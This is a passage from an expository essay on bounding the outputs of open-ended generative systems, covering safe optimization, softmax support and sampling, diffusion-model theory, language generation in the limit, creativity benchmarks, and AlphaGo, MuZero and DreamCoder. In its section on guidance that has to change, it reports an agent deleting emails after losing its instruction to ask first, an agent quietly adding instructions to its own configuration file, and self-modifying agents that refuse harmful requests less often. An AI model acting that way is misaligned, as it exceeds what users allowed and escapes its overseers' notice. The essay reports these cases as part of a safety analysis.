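The picture benchmark is hard because the algorithm benefits from what the 2015 paper calls goal switching, in which a good candidate for one niche descends from a candidate for a distant one. This happens often, so closing off the unwanted niches may remove stepping stones to wanted ones. Ecoffet and colleagues thought a search might use relations of meaning between niches to avoid the unwanted ones. That could lower the risk, but it would be a bound only if someone could show that no permitted step leads to an unwanted picture. They asked for something weaker, "a certain level of confidence".

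Nobody appears to have published results on the benchmark in the six years since, though work on safe optimization comes close. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (2024) defines the problem as minimizing f(x) while keeping each of several safety measures within its limit, s<sub>j</sub>(x) ≤ h<sub>j</sub>, starting from candidates known to be safe. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (2022) adds a budget for unsafe evaluations, which may be zero in a medical application. An engineer with several identical robots can break a few, so the number of spares determines the budget.

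One generic method redraws a proposed candidate if the nearest one already tried was unsafe. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) uses it for comparison and reports how many unsafe evaluations each method makes. This rule can fail in the six-atom example. If only trees are safe and the search has tried only the starting chain, the method would let it try an unsafe ring made by adding one bond, because the nearest candidate already tried is the chain, which was safe.

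To rule out unsafe trials, one needs to know something about how untried candidates behave. Suppose a robot's joint can safely bear at most 100 newtons, a trial at one angle produces 60, and the force never changes by more than 10 newtons per degree. Every angle within four degrees is then safe. The engineer can try an angle at the edge of this range and repeat the calculation, which may extend the range. This is the step condition again, and the guarantee holds only if the limit of 10 newtons per degree is correct.

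Robots can also learn to predict the danger. In *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (2022), the robot chooses only among movements that its model predicts will end in a safe state. In one version of the rule, a safety score runs from about 0 at the edge of the unsafe region to about 1 far from it, and the predicted score of the next state must exceed s × (1 − s), where s is the current score. The threshold is 0.09 at both s = 0.9 and s = 0.1, so the robot is almost free to explore when its score is 0.9 but can hardly move closer to danger when its score is 0.1. The rule restricts only predicted scores, so the robot can still fall if a prediction is wrong.

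### Guidance that has to change

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the conference version of *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, doubt that constraints chosen once can control an open-ended system. By the definition they adopt, such a system keeps producing artefacts that are both new and learnable. New means that an observer who stops learning at some moment will always meet later artefacts that are harder to predict, and learnable means that an observer who keeps watching predicts better. In their view, open-ended AI gives up control for creativity, "requiring continually updated guidance".

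They also define how a safety assessment goes out of date. An artefact is acceptably safe if the current observer estimates its expected harm to be at most a threshold ε. The assessment fails if the expected harm of a later artefact, judged from the same position, exceeds ε.

Both definitions concern forecasts, and neither rules out a lasting bound. A mask could keep two hits apart in a drum machine even if its patterns became ever harder to predict. Sheth and colleagues allow for such bounds. They suggest that some rules should never be violated, and recommend sandboxes and limits on real-world actions while oversight methods improve.

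Their argument is much stronger where nobody can describe B once and for all. A filter on a molecule generator might block every compound on a list of known poisons. This bounds the output, but someone has to keep adding newly invented poisons to the list. Each addition preserves the earlier guarantees, because the longer list still blocks everything the shorter one did. If updates can also remove entries, the only lasting bound is the set of everything that some future version of the filter might pass.

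One of their proposals is to use overseers that evolve alongside the system and may themselves be open-ended. These might catch dangers a fixed filter would miss. But an overseer that changes its own criteria is another generator with changing rules, so a guarantee requires bounding its decisions too. Another proposal keeps exploration within a small distance of behaviour known to be safe. But if every new behaviour that passes a check is added to the known safe set, many small steps can lead far from where the system began.

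They cite reports of single incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that acts on a user's accounts. In one, the agent had been told to ask before acting, but lost that instruction when the program condensed its working memory, and began deleting emails. In another, an agent set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. In both cases the guidance was text the system could lose or edit. A confirmation step built into the email service would still have worked after the agent lost the instruction, so the first case supports an imposed bound at least as well as it supports updated guidance.

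Later experiments examine whether agents stay safe as they change. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports that Shao and colleagues found four ways in which agents that modify themselves become less safe: changes to the model's parameters, accumulated memories, corrupted tools and degraded workflows. Models that trained themselves refused harmful requests less often, and stored experience could override the original constraints. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tests the effect of accumulated memories more cleanly. In its household experiment, agents gather experience only from harmless tasks, then receive harmful instructions from a separate set. The experiment measures the share of those instructions that succeed. A rise after the harmless tasks would mean that a safety check made before them was out of date.

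Success rates of this kind can support the claim that assessments go out of date, but even a rate of zero doesn't prove a bound. The experiments also measure what agents do when other actions are open to them, whereas an imposed limit is meant for cases where an agent's disposition has changed without anyone noticing.

Sheth and colleagues reply to sceptics who think that open-ended systems are too hard to constrain, and that attempts to do so will either fail or destroy what makes the systems useful. They say they want early analysis of risks, not broad restrictions. This doesn't address the objection that constraints will fail. A typed channel partly does, since it constrains even a system that nobody can predict. Whether a constraint makes a system less useful depends on the application. A thermostat works just as well when its channel carries only eleven numbers, but a research assistant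 restricted to eleven possible answers would be of little use.

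## What language and image models can and cannot produce

A research assistant built on a language model needs a far wider output channel than a thermostat does. The width of that channel depends on the model's support, which is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. The model cannot produce anything outside its support, so the support is a bound on its outputs.

### Support and probability

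At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>z<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>z<sub>2</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>z<sub>N</sub></sup>)

Since e raised to any power is positive, every token gets some probability, however low its score. A model with 50,000 tokens can therefore write any of 50,000<sup>100</sup> texts of 100 tokens, which is about 10<sup>470</sup>. (Computers round extremely small numbers to zero, which removes some tokens at some steps, but nobody chooses which ones.)

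This bound is uninformative because it is the whole outer set, including every poison recipe and every false statement of that length. An untrained model with random scores can produce the same outputs, so training changes only their probabilities.

The probability of any particular text is often tiny. A text of 100 tokens, each with a 1 per cent chance of being chosen, has a probability of 10<sup>−200</sup>. If ten billion people each drew a billion texts a second for a thousand years, they would almost certainly never see it. But a recipe has a vast number of possible wordings, and the chance of getting some version of it is the sum of their probabilities. A text's probability also depends on the prompt, and may rise from 10<sup>−200</sup> to nearly 1 if the user types out the text and asks the model to repeat it.

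Conversely, a model can have every word available and still keep choosing the same one. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) gave models the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible. GPT-5.4 included "quasar" in 39 of 40 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40, even at a temperature of 2. Temperature divides every token's score before the softmax. If two tokens score 4 and 0, the odds between them are about 55 to 1 at temperature 1 and about 7 to 1 at temperature 2. A higher temperature evens out the odds, but no temperature above zero changes which tokens are in the support.

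### Truncated sampling

Many systems drop unlikely tokens before choosing the next one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Suppose a model has written "Add a pinch of" and assigns probabilities to only five possible next words: salt (0.50), sugar (0.30), pepper (0.15), saffron (0.04) and arsenic (0.01). Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps salt and sugar and rescales their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps salt, sugar and pepper, whose probabilities add up to 0.95.

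Truncation greatly shrinks the set of texts a model can produce. With k = 40, a given prompt allows at most 40<sup>100</sup> texts of 100 tokens, about 10<sup>160</sup>, which is fewer than one in 10<sup>309</sup> of the texts possible without truncation. One can easily check whether a text falls within this bound by running the model along it and seeing whether each token is among the 40 allowed at that step.

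But the bound excludes unlikely tokens, which may not be the ones anyone wants excluded. In the example, saffron disappears along with arsenic. If the text had begun "The poisoner's recipe read: add a pinch of", arsenic might have ranked first and survived any truncation. To show that no prompt leads to arsenic, someone would have to examine every prompt. A grammar mask is easier to reason about, because it removes tokens by a rule that doesn't depend on the model's scores.

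### Images made from training patches

For some image models, researchers have worked out what the outputs will be. A diffusion model learns by watching noise gradually ruin its training images, and generates an image by running this process backwards, starting from pure noise. At each moment it estimates the score function, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make the picture more probable. (This is unrelated to the scores of tokens.)

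Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with a puzzle identified in earlier work. A model that learnt the score function of a finite training set perfectly could only reproduce its training images, so the training set would tightly bound its outputs. As the noise is removed, the picture moves towards the training image it most resembles, and the pull strengthens as the resemblance grows. Anything original that a real model produces therefore comes from learning the score function imperfectly.

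Kamb and Ganguli trace this failure to two properties of convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. One is locality, meaning the change to a pixel depends only on nearby pixels. The other is translational equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network has no information about where in the picture a pixel is. They worked out the best estimate of the score function under each constraint.

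| Constraint on the network | What the best estimate produces |
|---|---|
| None | Training images |
| Equivariance only | Training images shifted to a new position |
| Locality only | Mosaics in which each patch comes from the same position in some training image |
| Both | Mosaics of patches from any position in any training image |

With both constraints, the estimate for a pixel x is a weighted average over every patch q in the training set:

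estimate at x = Σ<sub>q</sub> w<sub>q</sub> · (√a · q<sub>centre</sub> − current value of x) / (1 − a)

Here a measures how much of the original image remains, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a clean picture). Each patch pulls the pixel towards the value of its own centre. Its weight, w<sub>q</sub>, is the probability that the area around x started out as that patch, and is proportional to

exp(−d<sub>q</sub>² / 2(1 − a))

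where d<sub>q</sub> is the distance, over all the patch's pixels, between the area around x and the patch dimmed by √a. Suppose two patches have squared distances of 4 and 6. When 1 − a is 0.5, the closer patch outweighs the other by about 7 to 1. If the distances stayed the same while 1 − a fell to 0.1, it would do so by about 22,000 to 1. Near the end, one patch decides each pixel.

By their theorem, if the process converges, every pixel in the finished picture has exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. In their simplest example, the training set contains one all-black image and one all-white image, and patches are 3 × 3 pixels. Every output pixel must then be black or white and match the majority of the nine pixels in the patch centred on it.

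This bound is informative, and anyone could write it down from the training set before the program runs. It excludes grey, and it excludes a lone black pixel on a white background, because the pixel's eight white neighbours outnumber it. But it allows far more than the two training images. On a 32 × 32 grid whose edges wrap around, vertical stripes satisfy the rule if each is at least two pixels wide. There are 4,870,846 such pictures, including the two training images.

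### How well the theory predicts real networks

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two kinds of convolutional network, ResNets and UNets, trained on small images of digits, clothes, objects and faces. They gave the theory and each network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. They had to fit one quantity, the patch size, to the networks. The patch size shrinks as the picture forms.

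The r² between the theory's predictions and the network's pictures measures how well they agree, and is 1 for a perfect match. For the network that matched best, the median r² was 0.94 on the digits and 0.96 on the faces. For the object pictures (the CIFAR10 dataset), the paper's abstract gives 0.95 and its results section gives 0.90. Both are high for a theory that predicts each picture individually.

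The theory also predicts the mistakes. Networks trained on clothes sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the theory's pictures had the same faults. Late in the process, each pixel responds only to an area less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the picture turn into legs regardless of how many legs there already are. In Wiggins's terms, such trousers are an aberration, because they are unacceptable as a whole even though every patch is acceptable.

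The theory does not fully account for the attention layers in many diffusion models, which let every part of a picture influence every other part and so break the assumption of locality. For a UNet with attention trained on CIFAR10, the unmodified theory reached a median r² of 0.77 on 100 pictures, compared with 0.48 for a prediction based on memorised training images. In the largest group of cases, the network seemed to form a coherent object from the theory's mosaic and smooth the background. Kamb and Ganguli leave a full account of attention to later work, and they did not test large text-to-image systems.

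Even where the theory works best, it bounds the outputs of the idealised network and only predicts those of the trained one. A median r² of 0.94 allows for some pictures that break the patch rule, and Kamb and Ganguli expect trained models to follow the rule only approximately. The only certain bound on a trained network's outputs is still the set of all pixel grids. A tighter bound would require a limit on how far the network can ever depart from the theory.

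### Staying valid without knowing the language

No comparable theory predicts the individual texts a language model will produce, but some theorems describe what any text generator can achieve by learning from examples. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an opponent secretly picks a language, K, from a possibly infinite list of candidates, each of which is an infinite set of strings. The opponent reveals K's strings one at a time, in any order, eventually showing all of them. After each string, the player must name a new string that belongs to K, and is never told whether the answer was right. The player may ask whether a string belongs to a given candidate, but not whether it belongs to K.

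In an older version of the game, from Mark Gold in 1967, the player must name K itself, which is often impossible. Suppose the candidates are "all integers" and "all integers from n upwards" for every n. The opponent reveals 0, −1, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the player guesses "from −1 upwards". The opponent then reveals −2 and continues counting upwards until the player guesses "from −2 upwards", and the pattern repeats. If the player ever stops making these guesses, the opponent keeps counting upwards and the player has missed the right answer. Otherwise the opponent eventually reveals every integer, so the right answer is "all integers", but the player never settles on it.

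In this example, the player can easily produce new members of K by naming an integer larger than any seen so far. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every list of candidates, the player has a similar method that, from some point on, produces only new members of K.

Their method looks for critical candidates. A candidate is critical if it contains every example so far and lies inside every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them. At step t the player considers the first t candidates and answers from the last critical one. Take this list, with the even numbers as K:

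1. all positive whole numbers
2. multiples of 3
3. even numbers
4. multiples of 4
5. multiples of 8

Suppose the opponent has shown only 24, repeating it until the player is considering all five candidates. Every candidate contains 24, but only the first two are critical, because the even numbers do not lie inside the multiples of 3. The player answers 3, which is wrong. When the opponent shows 8, the multiples of 3 drop out. The other four candidates are nested, so the player answers from the multiples of 8 and says 16. This is right, but the multiples of 8 are only a quarter of the even numbers.

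In general, K becomes critical at some point and stays so, because every earlier candidate that does not contain all of K is eventually ruled out by a string the opponent shows. After that, the last critical candidate is either K or a subset of K, so every answer is valid, though the player never learns when this point has been reached.

This guarantee is weaker than a bound, because the early answers may be wrong and nobody can describe K beforehand. For a finite list, though, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every answer is valid after a fixed number of distinct examples. The player can choose an answer from the overlap of all the candidates that contain the examples. In the five-candidate list, one example, 24, is enough. The overlap is then the multiples of 24, so the player can safely say 48. In other lists, some candidates may overlap in only a few strings. Once the player has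 seen more examples than the largest finite overlap contains, the remaining candidates must share infinitely many strings.

That number is known before the game starts. For infinite lists, there may be no such number. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) studies a weaker guarantee, in which the number may depend on K but not on the order of the examples. According to *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024), Charikar and Pabbaraju showed that a player who can only ask whether a given string belongs to a given candidate cannot always meet even this guarantee.

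### The cost in coverage

The safe answers in these examples cover only part of K. A player who says only multiples of 24 is always right but never names 2 or 10. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this a tension between validity and breadth and ask whether it is unavoidable.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study generators that see random examples from an unknown language K, which belongs to a known list of candidates. The goal is a generator whose possible outputs come to match the unseen strings of K exactly. They call an invalid output a hallucination and a failure to cover K mode collapse. They show that for most lists of candidates, a large class of generators, including models that predict one token at a time, cannot reach this goal.

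A generator that eventually covered all of the target language K could be used to identify K. Suppose the generator's possible outputs, together with the examples, eventually equalled K and stayed that way, and that a program could always tell whether the generator can produce a given string. One could then compare each candidate language with this combined set on the first ten strings, then the first hundred, and so on, each time guessing the earliest candidate that agrees. Every wrong candidate listed before K would eventually disagree on some string, so the guess would settle on K. But Gold showed that for many lists of candidate languages, no method can identify K from examples, so no such generator exists for those lists. Models that predict one token at a time generally allow a program to check whether they can produce a given string, since it can run the model along the string and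 see whether any token has probability zero.

An untruncated softmax model is at one extreme of this trade-off because its support includes every text, valid or invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues give an example of the other extreme, a model that outputs only "I am a language model", which never hallucinates but is almost useless. Truncation moves a model some way towards this second extreme, but doesn't guarantee that the remaining outputs are valid.

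Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the learner also receives strings labelled as not belonging to K, validity with full coverage is possible for every countable list of candidate languages. With valid examples alone, a learner that works down the list can get stuck on a candidate that contains all of K and more, because every valid string is consistent with it. One string labelled as invalid is enough to rule that candidate out, if the candidate contains it. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that the feedback language models receive after their main training, which marks some answers as bad, may play this role. But people can label only finitely many answers, and the theorem describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit.

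### The claim that language models only explore

None of these results shows whether a language model can transform a conceptual space. Franceschelli and Musolesi think it can't, because it only predicts likely text. They distinguish interpolation (looking between known examples), extrapolation (looking beyond them) and hyperpolation (leaving the dimensions in which the examples lie). A mathematician who knows only points on a line interpolates by picking a point between two others, extrapolates by going further along the line, and hyperpolates by stepping off it. They think language models can interpolate and extrapolate, but that transformation requires hyperpolation.

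They consider even GPT-5.2's derivation of a new formula in theoretical physics to be induction and extrapolation. The model simplified expressions, spotted a pattern and proposed a general rule, and another version of it found the same formula and a formal proof. A transformation, in their view, would be something like a new non-Euclidean geometry or an unprecedented style of art.

An untruncated model gives every string of tokens some probability, so a text that sets out such a geometry is in its support. It is therefore more accurate to say that the model is unlikely to produce the text than that it cannot, much as Luke and Cronin treat transformation as a change in likelihood. But being able to produce the text doesn't show that the model is capable of transformational creativity, because a program that picks tokens at random could also produce it, and nobody would credit that program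 with transforming anything.

Text can be likely and still break a domain's rules. "Suppose we drop the parallel postulate" breaks the rules of Euclidean geometry, but it is a likely sentence in a discussion of geometry because mathematicians have written many like it. Human language contains records of people changing rules, along with instructions for doing so. A model that follows its statistics closely might therefore propose a rule change and reason from it. Franceschelli and Musolesi would probably say that copying a known kind of change is not a real transformation. That standard is stricter than Boden's, which requires only that the old rules could not have generated the idea.

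Their argument is also in tension with their starting point. They set out to judge creativity by the product, and write that the output is enough to tell which of Boden's kinds it shows, but their case against transformation relies mostly on how the model works. Gelernter's geometry program, which produced the same proof as Pappus without using a third dimension, shows that judging by product and judging by process can lead to different answers. They also allow an exception for models whose later training has pushed them away from human text. Since developers commonly train models further with rewards for correct answers, the exception may cover many current models.

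The dispute matters less than it seems for bounding a model's outputs, because neither side provides a set that is certain to contain them. If Franceschelli and Musolesi are right, the outputs stay within existing human domains, but those domains include everything people have written about poisons.

### Prompting a model to change the rules

*Universe of Thoughts* tests whether a model does better when instructed to change rules. In the transformational mode, the model first lists the assumptions in a problem that could change, separately from the fixed requirements. It proposes five changes, such as removing, relaxing or inverting an assumption, and checks whether each one keeps the goal the same, leaves the problem as hard, and opens up new solutions. It then restates the problem under the changes that pass and searches for answers.

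The experiment used three invented problems: devising a traffic policy for a one-lane bridge, an electricity tariff that lowers peak demand, and a way to bring separate social groups together. Each method answered each problem ten times using GPT-4o. Ten PhD students scored the answers for novelty and usefulness, and the creativity score is the average of the two. In a separate test, HypoArena, models propose scientific hypotheses on 100 topics and another model judges them in pairs. That test used a smaller model, Qwen3-14B.

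| Method | Bridge | Tariff | Social groups | HypoArena pairs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 14.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 18.8% |
| Graph of Thoughts (enhanced) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 25.3% |
| Combinational mode | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 19.5% |
| Exploratory mode | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 32.7% |
| Transformational mode | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 17.3% |

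Changing the rules ranked first on the bridge and tariff tasks, though its 0.03 lead on the bridge task is small given only ten answers per method. On HypoArena, exploring ranked first, while changing the rules ranked sixth of seven methods despite using about 52 times as many tokens as a single prompt. The method's developers attribute this result to the tighter constraints on scientific hypotheses, which leave less room for useful rule changes. They also found that in seven of the twelve worst failures they examined, the rule change was reasonable but the final hypothesis made little use of it.

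It is hard to tell whether any of these answers is a transformation. One transformational answer to the bridge problem treats drivers as players in a game and imposes the equilibrium as a timetable. The automated novelty score measures how far an answer's central idea is from three or four conventional solutions that the researchers wrote down, so an unconventional answer that broke no rule would score well. The students' novelty scores correlated only weakly with the automated ones (0.22 across methods and problems).

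The fixed requirements don't bound the outputs either, because the method states them in the prompt and nothing enforces them. The students rated the transformational answers to the bridge problem 0.77 out of 1 on average for feasibility, which covers both obeying the constraints and being plausible. A rule change doesn't alter the network's weights or, if sampling isn't truncated, the set of outputs it can produce. It adds text to the prompt that makes some answers more likely.

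### What creativity tests miss

Schapiro and colleagues checked whether popular creativity tests predict how well language models do creative work. They ran four tests on 55 models from ten providers and compared the results with seven benchmarks that cover writing, giving varied answers, combining ideas and proposing research. They also removed the part of each benchmark score that a model's general ability explained.

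The Divergent Association Task was the best predictor of creative writing, with correlations of 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61 on three benchmarks, and it still helped predict writing after adjusting for the models' general ability. In the Remote Associates Test, a model has to find a word that links three others, such as "ice" for cream, skate and water. Its correlations with writing, between 0.44 and 0.62, were no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment, so it seems to measure how capable a model is overall.

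A process quite unlike imagination can also score high on the Divergent Association Task. A simple program that picks words by their distance from one another scored 94.1, while people averaged 78.4 and language models averaged 81.1.

No test predicted how varied a model's answers are when someone asks the same question repeatedly. In five models, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant made individual answers more surprising, raising the average score on the Divergent Association Task from 77.4 to 81.4. But it also narrowed the range of answers, cutting the average number of different words each model used across 40 answers from 296 to 97. Neither a single run of the test nor a model's average score would reveal this loss of variety.

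None of the four tests measures transformation, which Schapiro and colleagues call understudied. To measure it, someone would have to fix the rules of the space before judging the answers, as with Palladio's villas. One idea is superspace extrapolation, in which a system learns from examples in n dimensions and then has to handle examples in n + 1. Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that anyone could apply it across the full range of AI uses, because designing each larger space would itself require transformational creativity.

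Even a good test could not prove that a model never produces a transformational answer. If 40 independent answers contained no transformation, the chance of one on the next attempt could still be as high as 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ten thousand independent answers without a transformation would lower that limit to 0.03 per cent, but not to zero.

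## Systems that learn their own representations

A language model writes everything in the same fixed vocabulary of tokens. Other systems change how they describe their domain as they learn. A chess program may develop its own measures of a promising position, and a program that writes other programs may name routines and use them to build new ones. A new description can make a hard problem easy, but it does not necessarily change what the system can produce.

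### Three tests

Three tests separate the possible effects of a new representation:

- **Expression:** does the set of outputs the system can express change?
- **Reach:** does the set of outputs it can find within a fixed budget of time or steps change?
- **Acceptance:** do the acceptability rules (R) change?

A change in what the system can express can break any bound, even the outer set. A change in what its search can reach breaks only bounds that relied on the search being too slow to find something. A change in what it accepts affects the outputs only if the search uses R.

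The six-atom program described a graph by recording, for each of the 15 pairs of atoms, whether they have a bond. Trees have a shorter description, which Heinz Prüfer published in 1918. His method removes the lowest-numbered end atom, records the atom it was bonded to, and repeats until two atoms remain. The chain 1–2–3–4–5–6 becomes the list 2, 3, 4, 5. There are 6<sup>4</sup> = 1,296 lists of four numbers from 1 to 6, and each stands for exactly one tree.

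If the program switches to this notation, it can no longer draw a ring, because no list represents one. Its outer set shrinks from 32,768 graphs to 1,296, so expression changes. Reach changes too, because a random list always represents a tree, while only about 4 per cent of random bond graphs are trees. R can stay the same. Adding double bonds enlarges the outer set, so it has the opposite effect on expression.

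In both examples, the new description is also the output format. Most systems that learn representations change only their internal description and still produce outputs in the old format.

### Move 37

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AlphaGo as combining learning from examples, learning from reward, networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions, and a search through possible continuations. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. David Silver, who led the project, told reporters that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) treats the move as a leading example of knowledge that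 only a machine had.

A Go board has 361 points, and on each turn a player either places a stone on an empty one or passes, so a player never has more than 362 options. AlphaGo's move 37 was one of them. The rules of Go stayed the same, so neither expression nor acceptance changed.

Reach is harder to assess. A beginner could have put a stone on that point by accident, so the move was always reachable in one step. Training changed which moves AlphaGo's search would rate as good in the time available. The reach test is informative here only if it is limited to moves that the search would select for their value.

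If the conceptual space is instead "moves a professional would consider", Move 37 was an aberration, and players who came to accept such moves were changing their own R. Professional taste would have failed as a bound on AlphaGo's moves, but the rules of Go were a correct bound that anyone could use without understanding AlphaGo's networks.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, without human games, but it was given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three uses of the rules in AlphaZero's search: working out the position after each move, removing illegal moves, and recognising the end of a game. AlphaZero therefore examined only legal lines of play.

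Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced all three uses with a learned model in a system called MuZero. It has three functions, which training adjusts together:

- s<sub>0</sub> = h(observations so far) turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers.
- r<sub>k</sub>, s<sub>k</sub> = g(s<sub>k−1</sub>, a<sub>k</sub>) takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
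- p<sub>k</sub>, v<sub>k</sub> = f(s<sub>k</sub>) predicts which actions are promising and how well things will turn out.

To choose a move, MuZero applies h once and then uses g and f repeatedly to examine possible futures. It is trained to predict rewards, promising actions and outcomes accurately. Training does not require the hidden state to match the real position, or even to contain enough information to reconstruct it. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the system can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

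MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It beat the previous best system in 42 of 57 Atari games. Its learned model of Go supported searches of up to ten seconds per move, although searches during training had taken only about a tenth of a second. In the Atari games, longer searches stopped helping at around 100 simulated futures per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

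MuZero is free to form its own hidden states, but its moves come from a fixed set. In a board game, the program removes illegal moves at the start of each search, where it can consult the real game. It doesn't remove them deeper in the search, so MuZero may consider a sequence that contains an illegal chess move, but it can't play one. On Atari it chooses from at most 18 joystick actions. If it chooses an action every fourth frame, a game of the maximum length, 108,000 frames, contains 27,000 choices. The actions in such a game must therefore form one of at most 18<sup>27,000</sup> possible sequences, a number with 33,893 digits.

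A bound on a generator that changes its search rules has to hold for every rule it might adopt. MuZero changes its rules by adjusting millions of weights, and nobody can examine every setting. Its outputs can still be bounded, because every setting feeds the same final step, which picks one action from the same set.

However, a learned representation makes it harder to restrict what a system considers while planning. Each point in AlphaZero's search is a real position, so an engineer could forbid the search from examining, say, any line that gives up the queen. Each point in MuZero's search is an array of numbers with no required meaning, so a test for "has lost the queen" would itself have to be learned and might be wrong. The moves MuZero plays are still as easy to restrict as AlphaZero's.

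### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the trained network's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes a position), although the network had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues tried to show that it had also learned concepts that people did not already have.

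They first compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. The raw positions varied in about the same number of independent ways, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for people. In a late layer of the network, the activations varied in 8,269 independent ways for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the human ones. AlphaZero's games may therefore contain something extra, but this comparison doesn't show what it is.

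To find individual concepts, they used AlphaZero's own search. In each position, the search prefers one line of play to others. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and looked for the simplest vector v such that

v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step t,

where z<sup>+</sup> stands for the activations along the preferred line and z<sup>−</sup> for those along a worse one. If the preferred line succeeds by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality points the other way. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, from different stages of its training, disagreed about the best move.

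The researchers then filtered the candidates twice. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions illustrating a concept, and trained it on some of those positions. The concept passed if this student then did better on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Second, they compared how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and patterns from human games could reconstruct each remaining vector. They removed 27.1 per cent of these because AlphaZero's patterns did not do consistently better. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters.

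The researchers then worked with four grandmasters. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They solved the first set unaided, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

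| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle the grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square at once. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The weakness mattered because in one continuation White sacrifices the queen for a bishop and a knight, which works only if the pawn has moved.

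Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of how far chance might have shifted the average) of 0.12. However, if each concept is treated as one observation, the standard error calculated from the published counts is at least 0.3. The evidence still favours learning, but it is considerably weaker.

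The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. It did make this comparison for the student networks, which improved much less when trained on random positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

If the grandmasters did learn, their reach changed, because they found good moves they had previously missed. All of these moves were legal, so expression and the rules of the game stayed the same. The new moves contradicted principles such as keeping the king safe and not trading a queen for lesser pieces. These principles are advice about where to search and what to value, so breaking them changes T or E rather than R, unless one defines the conceptual space as chess played by those principles.

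### How DreamCoder builds a library

AlphaZero's new concepts are vectors, which even Schut and colleagues struggle to put into words. DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) writes its new concepts as code, so one can check exactly what each one adds.

DreamCoder receives a set of tasks, each with a few examples, such as lists of numbers before and after sorting. It has to write a program that fits the examples. It starts with a small set of basic operations, or primitives, and repeats a cycle of three phases:

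1. **Waking.** The system tries programs in order of how likely a neural network considers them for the task, and keeps up to five of the best that work.
2. **Abstraction.** It rewrites those programs in equivalent forms, looks for pieces they have in common, and adds the most useful pieces to its library as named routines.
3. **Dreaming.** It trains the neural network to guess solutions, using half real tasks it has already solved and half invented ones. To invent a task, it assembles a random program from the library, runs it, and uses the results as examples.

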